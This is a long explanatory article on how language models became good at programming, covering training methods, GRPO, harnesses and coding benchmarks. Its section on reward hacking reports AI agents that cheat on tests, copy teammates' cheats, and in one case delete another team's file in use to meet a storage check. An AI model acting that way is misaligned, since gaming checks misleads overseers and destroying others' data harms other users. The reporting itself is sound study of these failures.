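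A model's own mistakes can have a similar effect. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares conversations that include the model's earlier answers with ones that leave them out. It gives examples of old errors carrying over into new answers, some from coding and some from GPT-5.2. Starting a new conversation after a bad answer can therefore make sense.

### Tokens, order and execution

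The vocabulary of tokens is another feature of the design that suits prose better than code. OpenAI added tokens for blank space for Codex, but the model still reads and writes text in chunks, without direct access to the characters inside them. This is probably one reason GPT-3 was so bad at spelling words backwards. A model that can write code can get around the problem by using a short program to reverse the word.

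Language models also write code in a different order from programmers. A model writes from the first token to the last and can't go back to change one, while a programmer might add an import at the top of a file after needing it further down, or insert a check in the middle of a finished function. A model that only continues text has to choose its imports before it has written the code that uses them. And when a programmer puts the cursor in the middle of a file, such a model can't use the code below the cursor, which may contain the best clue to what is missing.

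Developers can fix the second problem with fill-in-the-middle training, which doesn't change the network. They cut a training file into a beginning, a middle and an end, move the middle to the last position, and insert special tokens to mark the pieces. Then they train on next-token prediction as usual. The model learns to predict the middle from the code on both sides, and a code editor can rearrange a programmer's file in the same way.

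Chen and colleagues used a similar rearrangement to generate descriptions of code. Codex could easily write code from a docstring, because the docstring comes first in Python files, but it struggled to write a docstring for finished code. So they trained another version on functions with the docstring moved to the end. They graded its docstrings by hand and judged 20.3% correct, while a comparable model that wrote code got 32.2% of its functions right. Some of the docstrings resembled comments on GitHub but didn't describe the code, such as "I just found this function online".

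The order in which a model writes code matters less than it did in 2021, because models that reason before they answer can plan first, and coding agents can reopen a file and edit any line.

A model also runs no code during pretraining. A student can run a loop, see a wrong number and look for the reason, but the model gets the text of the loop and usually none of the values its variables take as it runs. Developers have since added training on test results and on records of running programs, but the early models learned to program without either, which raises the question of what they could have learned about how programs behave.

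### Can a model learn what code means from text?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn its meaning. They define form as the marks or sounds themselves, and meaning as the relation between these and something outside language, such as what the speaker wants. In their best-known thought experiment, a very clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict their messages so well that it can pass for one of them in small talk. But when the other person describes a catapult for coconuts, or asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

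They also apply the argument to code, defining a program's meaning as the function that takes its inputs to its outputs. They imagine a model trained on all the valid Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and argue that it could not learn what the programs do when they run.

This is a reasonable point about a model trained only on bare code, but real training text contains much more. Docstrings often include example inputs and their results, test files specify what a function should return, and tutorials show what a program prints. Bender and Koller accept that programs with unit tests could convey meaning, but only to a learner that its developer has equipped to identify and interpret the tests. The remaining disagreement is whether a model can learn that meaning by predicting tokens, without such help.

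Jin and Rinard (2023) tested this with a very small programming language in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. A robot moves around an 8-by-8 grid, and a program is a list of commands such as "move", "turn left" and "put down a marker". Each training text gave a specification, consisting of five starting grids and the resulting grids, followed by a program that produces those results. The texts never showed the grid between commands. After training on 500,000 such texts using only next-token prediction, the model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new specifications.

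Jin and Rinard then used probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from the numbers inside a model. After each command the model wrote, they used the probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The best probe scored 82.3%. The scores rose as the model got better at writing correct programs.

A probe can still mislead, because the model might store only a list of the commands so far and the probe might learn by itself where they lead. To rule this out, the researchers changed what the commands mean, so that "turn right", for example, made the robot move forward. They then trained new probes on the same internal numbers to predict where the robot would have gone under the new rules. If the model stored only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. Instead, the mid-sized probe fell from 79.1% to 66.7%,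 and the largest from 82.3% to 76.1%. The model therefore seems to have stored some of what the commands do as well as which commands it had written. The smaller drop for the largest probe suggests that a powerful probe can work out some of the commands' effects itself.

This is good evidence against the claim that predicting text can never teach a model what programs do, but it is limited. The language has five commands and no loops or conditions, and every training text came with inputs and outputs. Finding information inside a model also doesn't prove the model uses it.

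Tests on ordinary code give rougher evidence. CodeLlama is Meta's Llama 2 with further training on a large amount of code. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) compares versions of the two models with about 7 billion parameters. It reports that Llama 2 correctly predicted the output of 17.5% of 200 short Python functions, and CodeLlama 36.5%. Part of the gain may come from giving answers in the right format, but the extra training probably taught the model something about what code does.

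### Predicting what a program will do

Writing a program and working out its result are different skills, and early models were much better at the first. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) found in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* that models that could write short Python programs were generally unable to predict what a program would output for a given input. Even a short program can take many steps to run. A program that adds up the squares of the first thousand numbers fits on one line, but following it to find the answer takes a thousand steps, and a model that has to answer at once cannot carry them out.

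Models that reason before they answer can write down the steps, and they do far better. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes a test with 400 cases, mostly difficult contest programs in Python and C++. Without running any code, the models had to predict each program's output for a short and a long input. In one case, the short input had 5 characters and the output was 9, while the long input had 1,002 characters and the output was 251,502. For the long input, the models also had to give the values of certain variables at a chosen point inside a loop and just after it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

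| Model | Output, short input | Output, long input | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With reasoning, the best model is now good at a task that early models could hardly do. It still makes many more mistakes on longer inputs, although these also differ in other ways, such as the size of the numbers. The hardest program came from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The best model correctly answered 6 of 120 questions about it, and the other models answered none correctly. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what the newest ones can do.

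It is unclear how much the ability to predict a program's output helps a model write software. Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter version of its Code World Model on records of running Python programs. This raised its accuracy at predicting the output of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score at fixing problems in real software barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. A coding agent that can run a program also doesn't need to predict its output.

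Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Codoku*, therefore designed a test that an agent can't pass just by running the program. The agent gets a program with some variables, numbers and operators left blank, and must fill the blanks so that the program takes a prescribed path through its branches and loops and returns a prescribed value. An incomplete program can't run, and trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. Even a toy example with eight blanks has 16,200 possible fillings, of which six work. The agents could use any tools, including a checker that reported errors in an attempt, for up to an hour and $15 per puzzle. The five models solved between 39% and 77% of the small puzzles, and the best solved 54% of the large ones. Programmers don't face puzzles like these at work, but they do have to reason about code that is too incomplete to run.

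## What was added to make language models better at programming?

Most of what developers have added since Codex provides information about whether code works, which the pretraining loss does not measure. Some additions change the training text, some reward the model for programs that pass tests, and others change only the software around the model. Today's coding systems combine all three kinds with next-token prediction.

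### More code, and cleaner code

Codex was trained on 159 gigabytes of Python. AlphaCode, a system that DeepMind built for programming contests, was first trained on 715 gigabytes of code in twelve languages. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepMind cleaned this code much as OpenAI had cleaned Codex's data, and removed duplicates even when the copies differed in whitespace.

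The quality of training data can matter as much as the quantity. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft selected the files that a student could learn most from out of a collection of Python code. A small model trained on the whole collection leveled off at 12.2% on HumanEval. A model of the same size trained on the selected files reached 17.7% in less than half as many training steps.

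AlphaCode's developers also trained it on incorrect solutions. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on contest problems, because a model trained only on GitHub code could solve very few of them. Contest websites keep wrong submissions as well as right ones, so the developers put a label above each problem stating whether the solution that followed was correct. When AlphaCode tried a new problem, they always set the label to "correct". Codex had tended to follow buggy code with more buggy code, and the label uses the same tendency to match the preceding text to steer AlphaCode toward correct solutions.

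### Many attempts and a filter

The other idea behind AlphaCode was sampling on an enormous scale. A contest problem comes with a few example inputs and their answers, and the contest site grades submissions on hidden tests. The developers limited AlphaCode to ten submissions per problem, so it had to choose them well:

1. The model wrote up to a million programs for each problem, half in Python and half in C++. Random topic labels and difficulty ratings in the prompt made the programs more varied.
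2. Software ran every program on the example inputs and threw out the failures, which were about 99% of the total.
3. A second model invented more inputs. The right answers to these were unknown, but software could still group the surviving programs that gave the same outputs.
4. The system submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group.

The largest group is the most likely to be correct because correct programs have to agree with each other, while wrong ones can be wrong in many different ways.

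With a thousand samples per problem, AlphaCode solved 21.0% of one set of unseen problems, and with a million it solved 34.2%. Gaining those 13 percentage points took a thousand times as many samples, so improving the score this way quickly requires a lot of computation. Grouping accounted for 2.4 points of the final score. On about a tenth of the problems, no program passed even the example tests. DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) describes the procedure as a replacement for the trial and error of human contestants, but AlphaCode discarded failed programs without looking for the reason they failed, as a human would.

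OpenAI used a similar procedure with a much stronger model at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Its system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 programs for each part of each problem and could submit 50 per problem. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's paper, reports that the system scored 213 points out of 600, whereas choosing the 50 at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal, so the selection procedure had missed programs that were good enough for gold.

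Generating many programs, grouping them by behavior and ranking the groups remains useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) report using this method to reach a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download.

### Rewarding programs that pass

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same test results to change the model itself, whereas a filter only improves the output the user gets. The model writes programs, software runs them, and each program gets a reward of 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the rewarded programs.

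A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For one problem, the software samples a group of G programs and gives each a reward rᵢ. It then computes an advantage for each program, which measures how much better or worse the program did than its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

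Suppose two of eight programs pass. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each passing program and 0.0625 for each failing one. These average 0.1875 over the eight programs, and the square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

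Every token in a program receives the advantage of the whole program. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to increase

$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

Here Tᵢ is the number of tokens in program i, and ρ is the token's probability under the adjusted parameters divided by its probability when the model wrote the program. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a passing program had a probability of 0.10, raising it to 0.12 increases J, but raising it further has no additional effect on J. This prevents a few lucky programs from changing the model too much in one step. Some versions also subtract a penalty for moving far from the original model. An older algorithm, PPO, uses the same clipping but trains a second network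 to estimate the advantages. GRPO saves that computation by comparing programs within a group.

This training corrects a weakness of the pretraining loss, which weights every token equally. In the earlier example of a 60-token function, only two tokens decide whether it works. The other 58 appear in passing and failing programs alike, so GRPO's upward and downward pushes on them roughly cancel (2 × 1.73 ≈ 6 × 0.58). Most of the net change therefore falls on the two decisive tokens.

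The algorithm learns nothing when all eight programs fail, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A lone success gets a large advantage, +2.65, but if the model solves a problem only once in a hundred tries, just 7.7% of groups of eight will contain a success.

### What the rewards gained

OpenAI's paper gives ratings for a series of systems on Codeforces, a contest website whose ratings work much like those in chess.

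| System | Main addition | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none (answers without long reasoning) | 808 |
| o1-preview | reinforcement learning on reasoning | 1258 |
| o1 | further training | 1673 |
| o1-ioi | more reinforcement learning, on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi with a filter | rejects programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with full selection | also groups and ranks programs | 2214 |
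| o3 | more reinforcement learning, no hand-built selection | 2724 |

Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised o1-ioi's score by 285 points, about twice as much as its extra training on programming did. o3 later outperformed the full o1-ioi system without its added procedures for choosing among programs. It had learned to do some of the checking itself. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the two programs' answers on small inputs. OpenAI reports that such strategies emerged from training without anyone designing them.

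The gains on ordinary software were less consistent. Further training from o1-preview to o1 added 415 points on Codeforces but only 3 percentage points on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 tasks modeled on real development projects. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in real open-source software, o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. These models may differ in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of these gains.

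DeepSeek published more about its training. For R1-Zero, it applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, and the model's score on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The company's main reasoning model, R1, was also trained on some examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 solved 65.9% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, compared with 36.2% for V3, a model built on the same pretrained base. R1's lead on SWE-bench Verified was much smaller, at 49.2% to 42.0%. DeepSeek attributed this to having done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, because checking the work takes so long.

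Wei, Duchenne and colleagues at Meta avoided this delay in *SWE-RL* (2025) by running no tests. Their reward was the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's change to a project and the change its programmers had made, or −1 if the answer was in the wrong format. A version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters trained this way reached 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.2% for the same model trained on worked examples. This result is a little surprising, because similarity is a poor measure of whether code is correct. However, a graded reward lets the model learn from a group of attempts even when none of them is right.

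### Records of running programs

Meta's Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model released in 2025, had an extra training stage on what happens when programs run. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this stage came between ordinary pretraining and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The training text for this stage includes execution traces, which record the values of a program's variables after each line runs. Suppose a function adds up a list by starting with `s = 0` and adding each number `x` in turn. For the list [3, 4], the trace shows s at 0, then x at 3 and s at 3, then x at 4 and s at 7, and then a returned value of 7. The model still predicts the next token, but to predict the 7 it has to work out the result of the addition. A computer can produce traces in any quantity by running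 programs.

The benefit seems narrow, since traces did not help Meta's 8-billion-parameter version fix real software. The full model solved 53.9% of SWE-bench Verified, or 65.8% when it could make several attempts and choose among them. But it had also trained on records of agents at work and gone through reinforcement learning, so these scores don't show how much the traces contributed. Other researchers have combined traces with rewards. ExecVerify, for example, uses GRPO and rewards the model for correct statements about what happens while a program runs.

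### Tools and the harness

A harness lets a model act by running commands that the model writes. The model writes a request, such as "run the tests in this folder", in an agreed format. The harness pauses the model, runs the command, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. The model's next tokens can then depend on the result, such as an error message, whereas AlphaCode had to start every program from scratch.

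The design of a model's tools can greatly affect how well it programs. In *SWE-agent* (2024), researchers at Princeton tested GPT-4 Turbo in several setups on 300 tasks from SWE-bench. It solved 2.7% when it received some relevant files and had to write a fix in one go, and 11.0% when it could use an ordinary command line. With commands designed for language models, it solved 18.0%. One of these was an editor that rejected any change containing a syntax error, and without that check the score fell to 15.0%.

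The 2026 comparison in which one model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another is weaker evidence than it looks, because it used only 50 tasks. If the two harnesses were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. It still makes sense to treat a published score as a measure of the model and its harness together.

Training and tools also depend on each other. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files, so it tested the model on SWE-bench with an existing harness that did not require those skills. It did train o1 to write and run code in a secure environment, so o1 could test a program and correct it before answering. Outside checks such as running the code become more valuable as tasks get longer.

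### New ability or better odds?

Reinforcement learning can only reward programs that the model already writes at least occasionally, so it may not teach the model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mostly doesn't. They reasoned that if training creates new ability, the trained model should solve more problems than the original even when both get hundreds of attempts, so they compared the share of problems each model solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k), for both small and large k.

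Their clearest figures come from mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with GRPO and tested it on problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Solved with 1 sample | Solved with 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is nearly 100% because it will almost certainly solve both problems given 256 samples for each. If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

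Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in code. In the results they published for one stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the original model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 20, all but one of which the original had also solved. They also found that the original model gave fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers in mathematics, which suggests it could have written them itself.

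Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, showed that much of the published evidence for this reversal is weak. Only one of nine publicly available trained models passed a proper statistical test for it, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for multiple tests. The limit on answer length also distorted results, because unfinished answers count as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one original model ran out of space on 30.6% of its answers and its trained version on 12.2%. On 1,060 fresh mathematics problems with a much higher limit, two small trained models did fall behind their original after somewhere between 10 and 60 samples, while two larger ones showed no clear loss.

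Yang also found that training affects equally hard problems very differently. One original model solved each of two contest problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and the other not at all. On average, training improved performance on hard problems, and the losses at high k came from the 2–3% of problems on which the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer. ProRL, one of the models that fell behind, had trained for unusually long, which counts against one reply to Yue and colleagues, that the training was too short.

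The disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability. Any model gives some tiny probability to every possible program, so with enough samples even random typing would succeed, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Training that raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in two has, for practical purposes, given it a new ability. But GRPO with groups of eight would almost never produce that first success, so the model would have to improve on easier problems first. Yue and colleagues suggested that training agents over many rounds of feedback might go further than the single-answer training they studied. Their results come from fairly small open models and may be weak evidence about the much larger training runs behind the leading models of 2026.

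The dispute matters less to programmers than it may seem. Someone who asks for a function wants one program that works, and both sides agree that reinforcement learning makes a model much more likely to produce it.

### Passing the test and missing the purpose

The reward depends only on the tests, so a program that passes them dishonestly earns as much as one that solves the problem. If one of the two passing programs in the example had stored the expected answers, it would still have received +1.73. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Honest mistakes can earn rewards too. Li, Choi and colleagues found that in earlier collections of contest problems, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed every test were wrong. They added more tests and reduced this to 4%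 in their own collection.

The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) gives the average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results and explains that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
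|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Only the large differences in this table are informative, since the range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Leading developers all use reinforcement learning, so it probably doesn't make heavy cheating unavoidable. Newer models also did better than older ones from the same company. Claude's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5.

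Cheating depends heavily on the situation, so a model with a low average rate may still cheat often in some situations. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. This may be partly because an agent could take that instruction as permission. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, so catching one cheat may not prevent others.

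Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it has found cheating in every test of ability it runs. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, as well as less trustworthy.

Hidden tests help because an agent can't store answers to inputs it has never seen. But they check only what their author thought of. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and a test that measured only free space would have passed.

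## How well do models score on coding tests, and what do the scores leave out?

The best models now score about 80% on the best-known tests of software engineering, which use problems from real projects. That is far higher than in 2023, and some of the remaining failures are due to flaws in the tests. But maintainers who reviewed code that had passed one of these tests would have rejected roughly half of it.

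### From single functions to whole projects

HumanEval, the set of short functions on which Codex scored 28.8% in 2021, is now too easy to distinguish between good models. Other small tests have also become too easy. By October 2026, 31 models had scored 100% on SvelteBench, one developer's test of code for the web toolkit Svelte. They included Gemma 4 31B, a small open model, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.3%. Opus is almost certainly better at programming, but a few mistakes determine the order near the top of an easy test.

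SWE-bench, which came out in 2023, replaced exercises with 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how a problem is built and graded:

1. The builders find an issue, a bug report or request that someone posted on GitHub, and the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a project's maintainers review before they merge it.
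2. They restore the project's code to its state before the fix.
3. They collect two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after, so it catches regressions, changes that break something that worked.
4. The model gets the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests. It produces a patch, a list of lines to remove and add.
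5. Software applies the patch and runs both groups. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

In one problem, from the Python toolkit Django, the username check wrongly accepted names ending in a line break. The check used the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, and in Python the final `$` matches both at the end of the text and just before a closing line break. The fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. A suitable test for the first group submits a name ending in a line break and passes only if Django rejects it. Tests in the second group can confirm that Django still accepts ordinary names.

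Some of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair, for example because the issue was too vague. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Most published scores are for this smaller set. The best model solved about 2% of the original problems in 2023, and by late 2025 the best systems solved over 70% of the Verified set. The two figures are not quite comparable because OpenAI had removed many of the unfair problems, but this can explain only a little of the rise.

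Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to be a harder coding test. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Models score much lower on a newer test. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test that uses private code the company licensed from other companies, with tasks such as calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, scored highest.

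| Test | Problems | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SvelteBench | small web components | 100% (31 models) | October 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 issues, public Python projects | 80.9% | February 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks, four languages | 80.3% | 2026 |
| Real-SWE | 10 tasks, private company code | 38.8% | September 2026 |

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 167 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 164 on the software engineering version. The index is useful for ranking models, but a score of 167 doesn't correspond to any share of problems solved.

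### Tests that mark good answers wrong

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the record rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were the cause, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

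The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138, was a test that depends on some detail of the original fix. One issue was a request for a tool that draws diagrams of Python code to use type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue, and the tests import that function by name. A working solution therefore fails if it gives its function a different name.

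In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the description did. One pull request for SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues with the same function. The model sees only one of the issues but has to pass tests for all three.

These faults limit how high an honest score can be. The engineers found them in 59.4% of the 138 problems they reviewed, which is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, so a record of 80.9% left very little room for improvement. The limit could be lower still, because the engineers did not review the other 362 problems.

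OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing the test. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. Automatic screening flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Engineers reviewed the same tasks separately, five to a task, and found 249 broken (34.1%).

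Some of these faults raise scores instead of lowering them. If the tests check too little, an incomplete solution can pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers chose this fault more often than any other. Another 24.7% have faults that should make a good solution fail, such as missing requirements or misleading instructions. A model that failed all of those tasks could score at most 75.3%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them. It may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code or seen the original fix.

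### Answers in the training data

Contamination means that a benchmark's problems or answers are in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially prone to it because its problems and solutions come from popular public projects that developers train models on.

OpenAI first noticed in its own model that remembering code from training could help solve test problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1, and implemented it.

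OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models on every problem in the set, for up to 15 turns each, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identification number of the Django username problem, produced the old pattern and the new one. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

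*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a different kind of evidence on contamination. Given only the text of an issue, models could name the faulty file 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but only 53% of the time for projects outside it. The paper also reports its own test, based on the theory that contamination should make models do better on older problems. It found no clear relation between a problem's age and the success rate of the top ten systems. This is weak evidence against contamination because all of the problems date from 2023 or earlier, so a model from 2025 could have seen the newest as easily as the oldest.

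The evidence shows that models remember some test answers, but not how much this raises their scores. Real-SWE avoids the problem by using private code, but its tasks are probably also harder, so we can't use its low scores to work out how much remembered answers raise scores on other tests.

### How much of a score is chance

Even a perfect set of 500 problems is only a sample of the problems a programmer might face. If a model would solve a share p of all such problems, its score on n of them has a standard error of

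$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{500}}\approx 0.018.$$

The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 3.5 percentage points in each direction. A model whose true success rate is 80% could therefore easily score 77% or 83%. The margin for the difference between two such models, tested on separate sets of problems, is about 5 points.

Models on a leaderboard attempt the same problems, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Problems that both solve or both fail say nothing about which is better. If the first model solves b problems that the second fails, and the second solves c that the first fails, then the difference is statistically significant roughly when

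$$|b-c|\ge 1.96\sqrt{b+c}.$$

Liu and colleagues applied an exact version of this test to the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as it stood in July 2026, with entries from 2023 to 2025. The top two systems had each solved 396 problems. They had both solved 378 and both failed 86, so each had solved 18 that the other missed. Among the top thirty systems, there were typically 61 problems that one of two neighbors solved and the other missed. One would need to lead by about 15 problems, or 3 percentage points, for the difference to be significant, but the typical lead was one problem. None of the 29 neighboring pairs differed significantly.

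Larger gaps can still be meaningful. Of the 435 possible pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly, and 41 still did after a strict correction for running so many tests. A buyer can learn almost nothing from a one-point lead on this leaderboard, but the system in first place is probably better than the one in thirtieth, which scored 8.8 points lower.

The top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified have 285 solved problems and 51 failed ones in common. Before any of these systems existed, people had estimated how long each problem would take to fix. They put almost half of the 285 at under 15 minutes and none at more than four hours. Much of a high score on the benchmark therefore comes from small repairs.

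When many systems of similar ability take a noisy test, the one that comes first has probably been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that this luck inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified by about 1.1 points, and places 13 models in the leading group.

The choice of projects matters more than this. The 500 problems are unevenly spread over 12 projects, so a system can raise its score by doing well on the largest ones. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) gives each project equal weight instead. This changed the gap by at least 1 point for 38 of the 45 pairs of systems in the top ten, and by at least 5 points for seven pairs. The best system then scored 78.0%, with a margin of error from 69.4% to 84.6%. That range is about twice as wide as the one the simple formula gives, because 12 projects are a small sample of the world's software.

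These margins also don't cover differences between runs or between harnesses. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved from 168 to 317 of the 500 problems across nine harnesses. The harnesses may not explain the whole range, since the teams that built them also put in different amounts of work. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that models' scores rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch improved its harness and test environments and let models use more tokens.

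Sampling error is a much bigger problem for Real-SWE. Its makers report 640 runs, which works out to eight attempts at each of ten tasks for each of eight combinations of model and harness. The top score, 38.8%, would have a margin of error of about 11 points if its 80 attempts were on 80 different tasks. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. At the extreme, if a model either always or never solved each task, the 80 attempts would provide only ten independent results, and the margin would be about 30 points.

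### Would the maintainers accept the code?

A patch can pass every test and still be something a project would not want. To study how often this happens, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers to review 296 patches (METR, 2026). The maintainers came from three of the SWE-bench projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all but 31 had passed the tests. The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub as they would normally review a proposed change, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

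Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's work on 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 50%. This adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good code from models about as often as they rejected the human patches.

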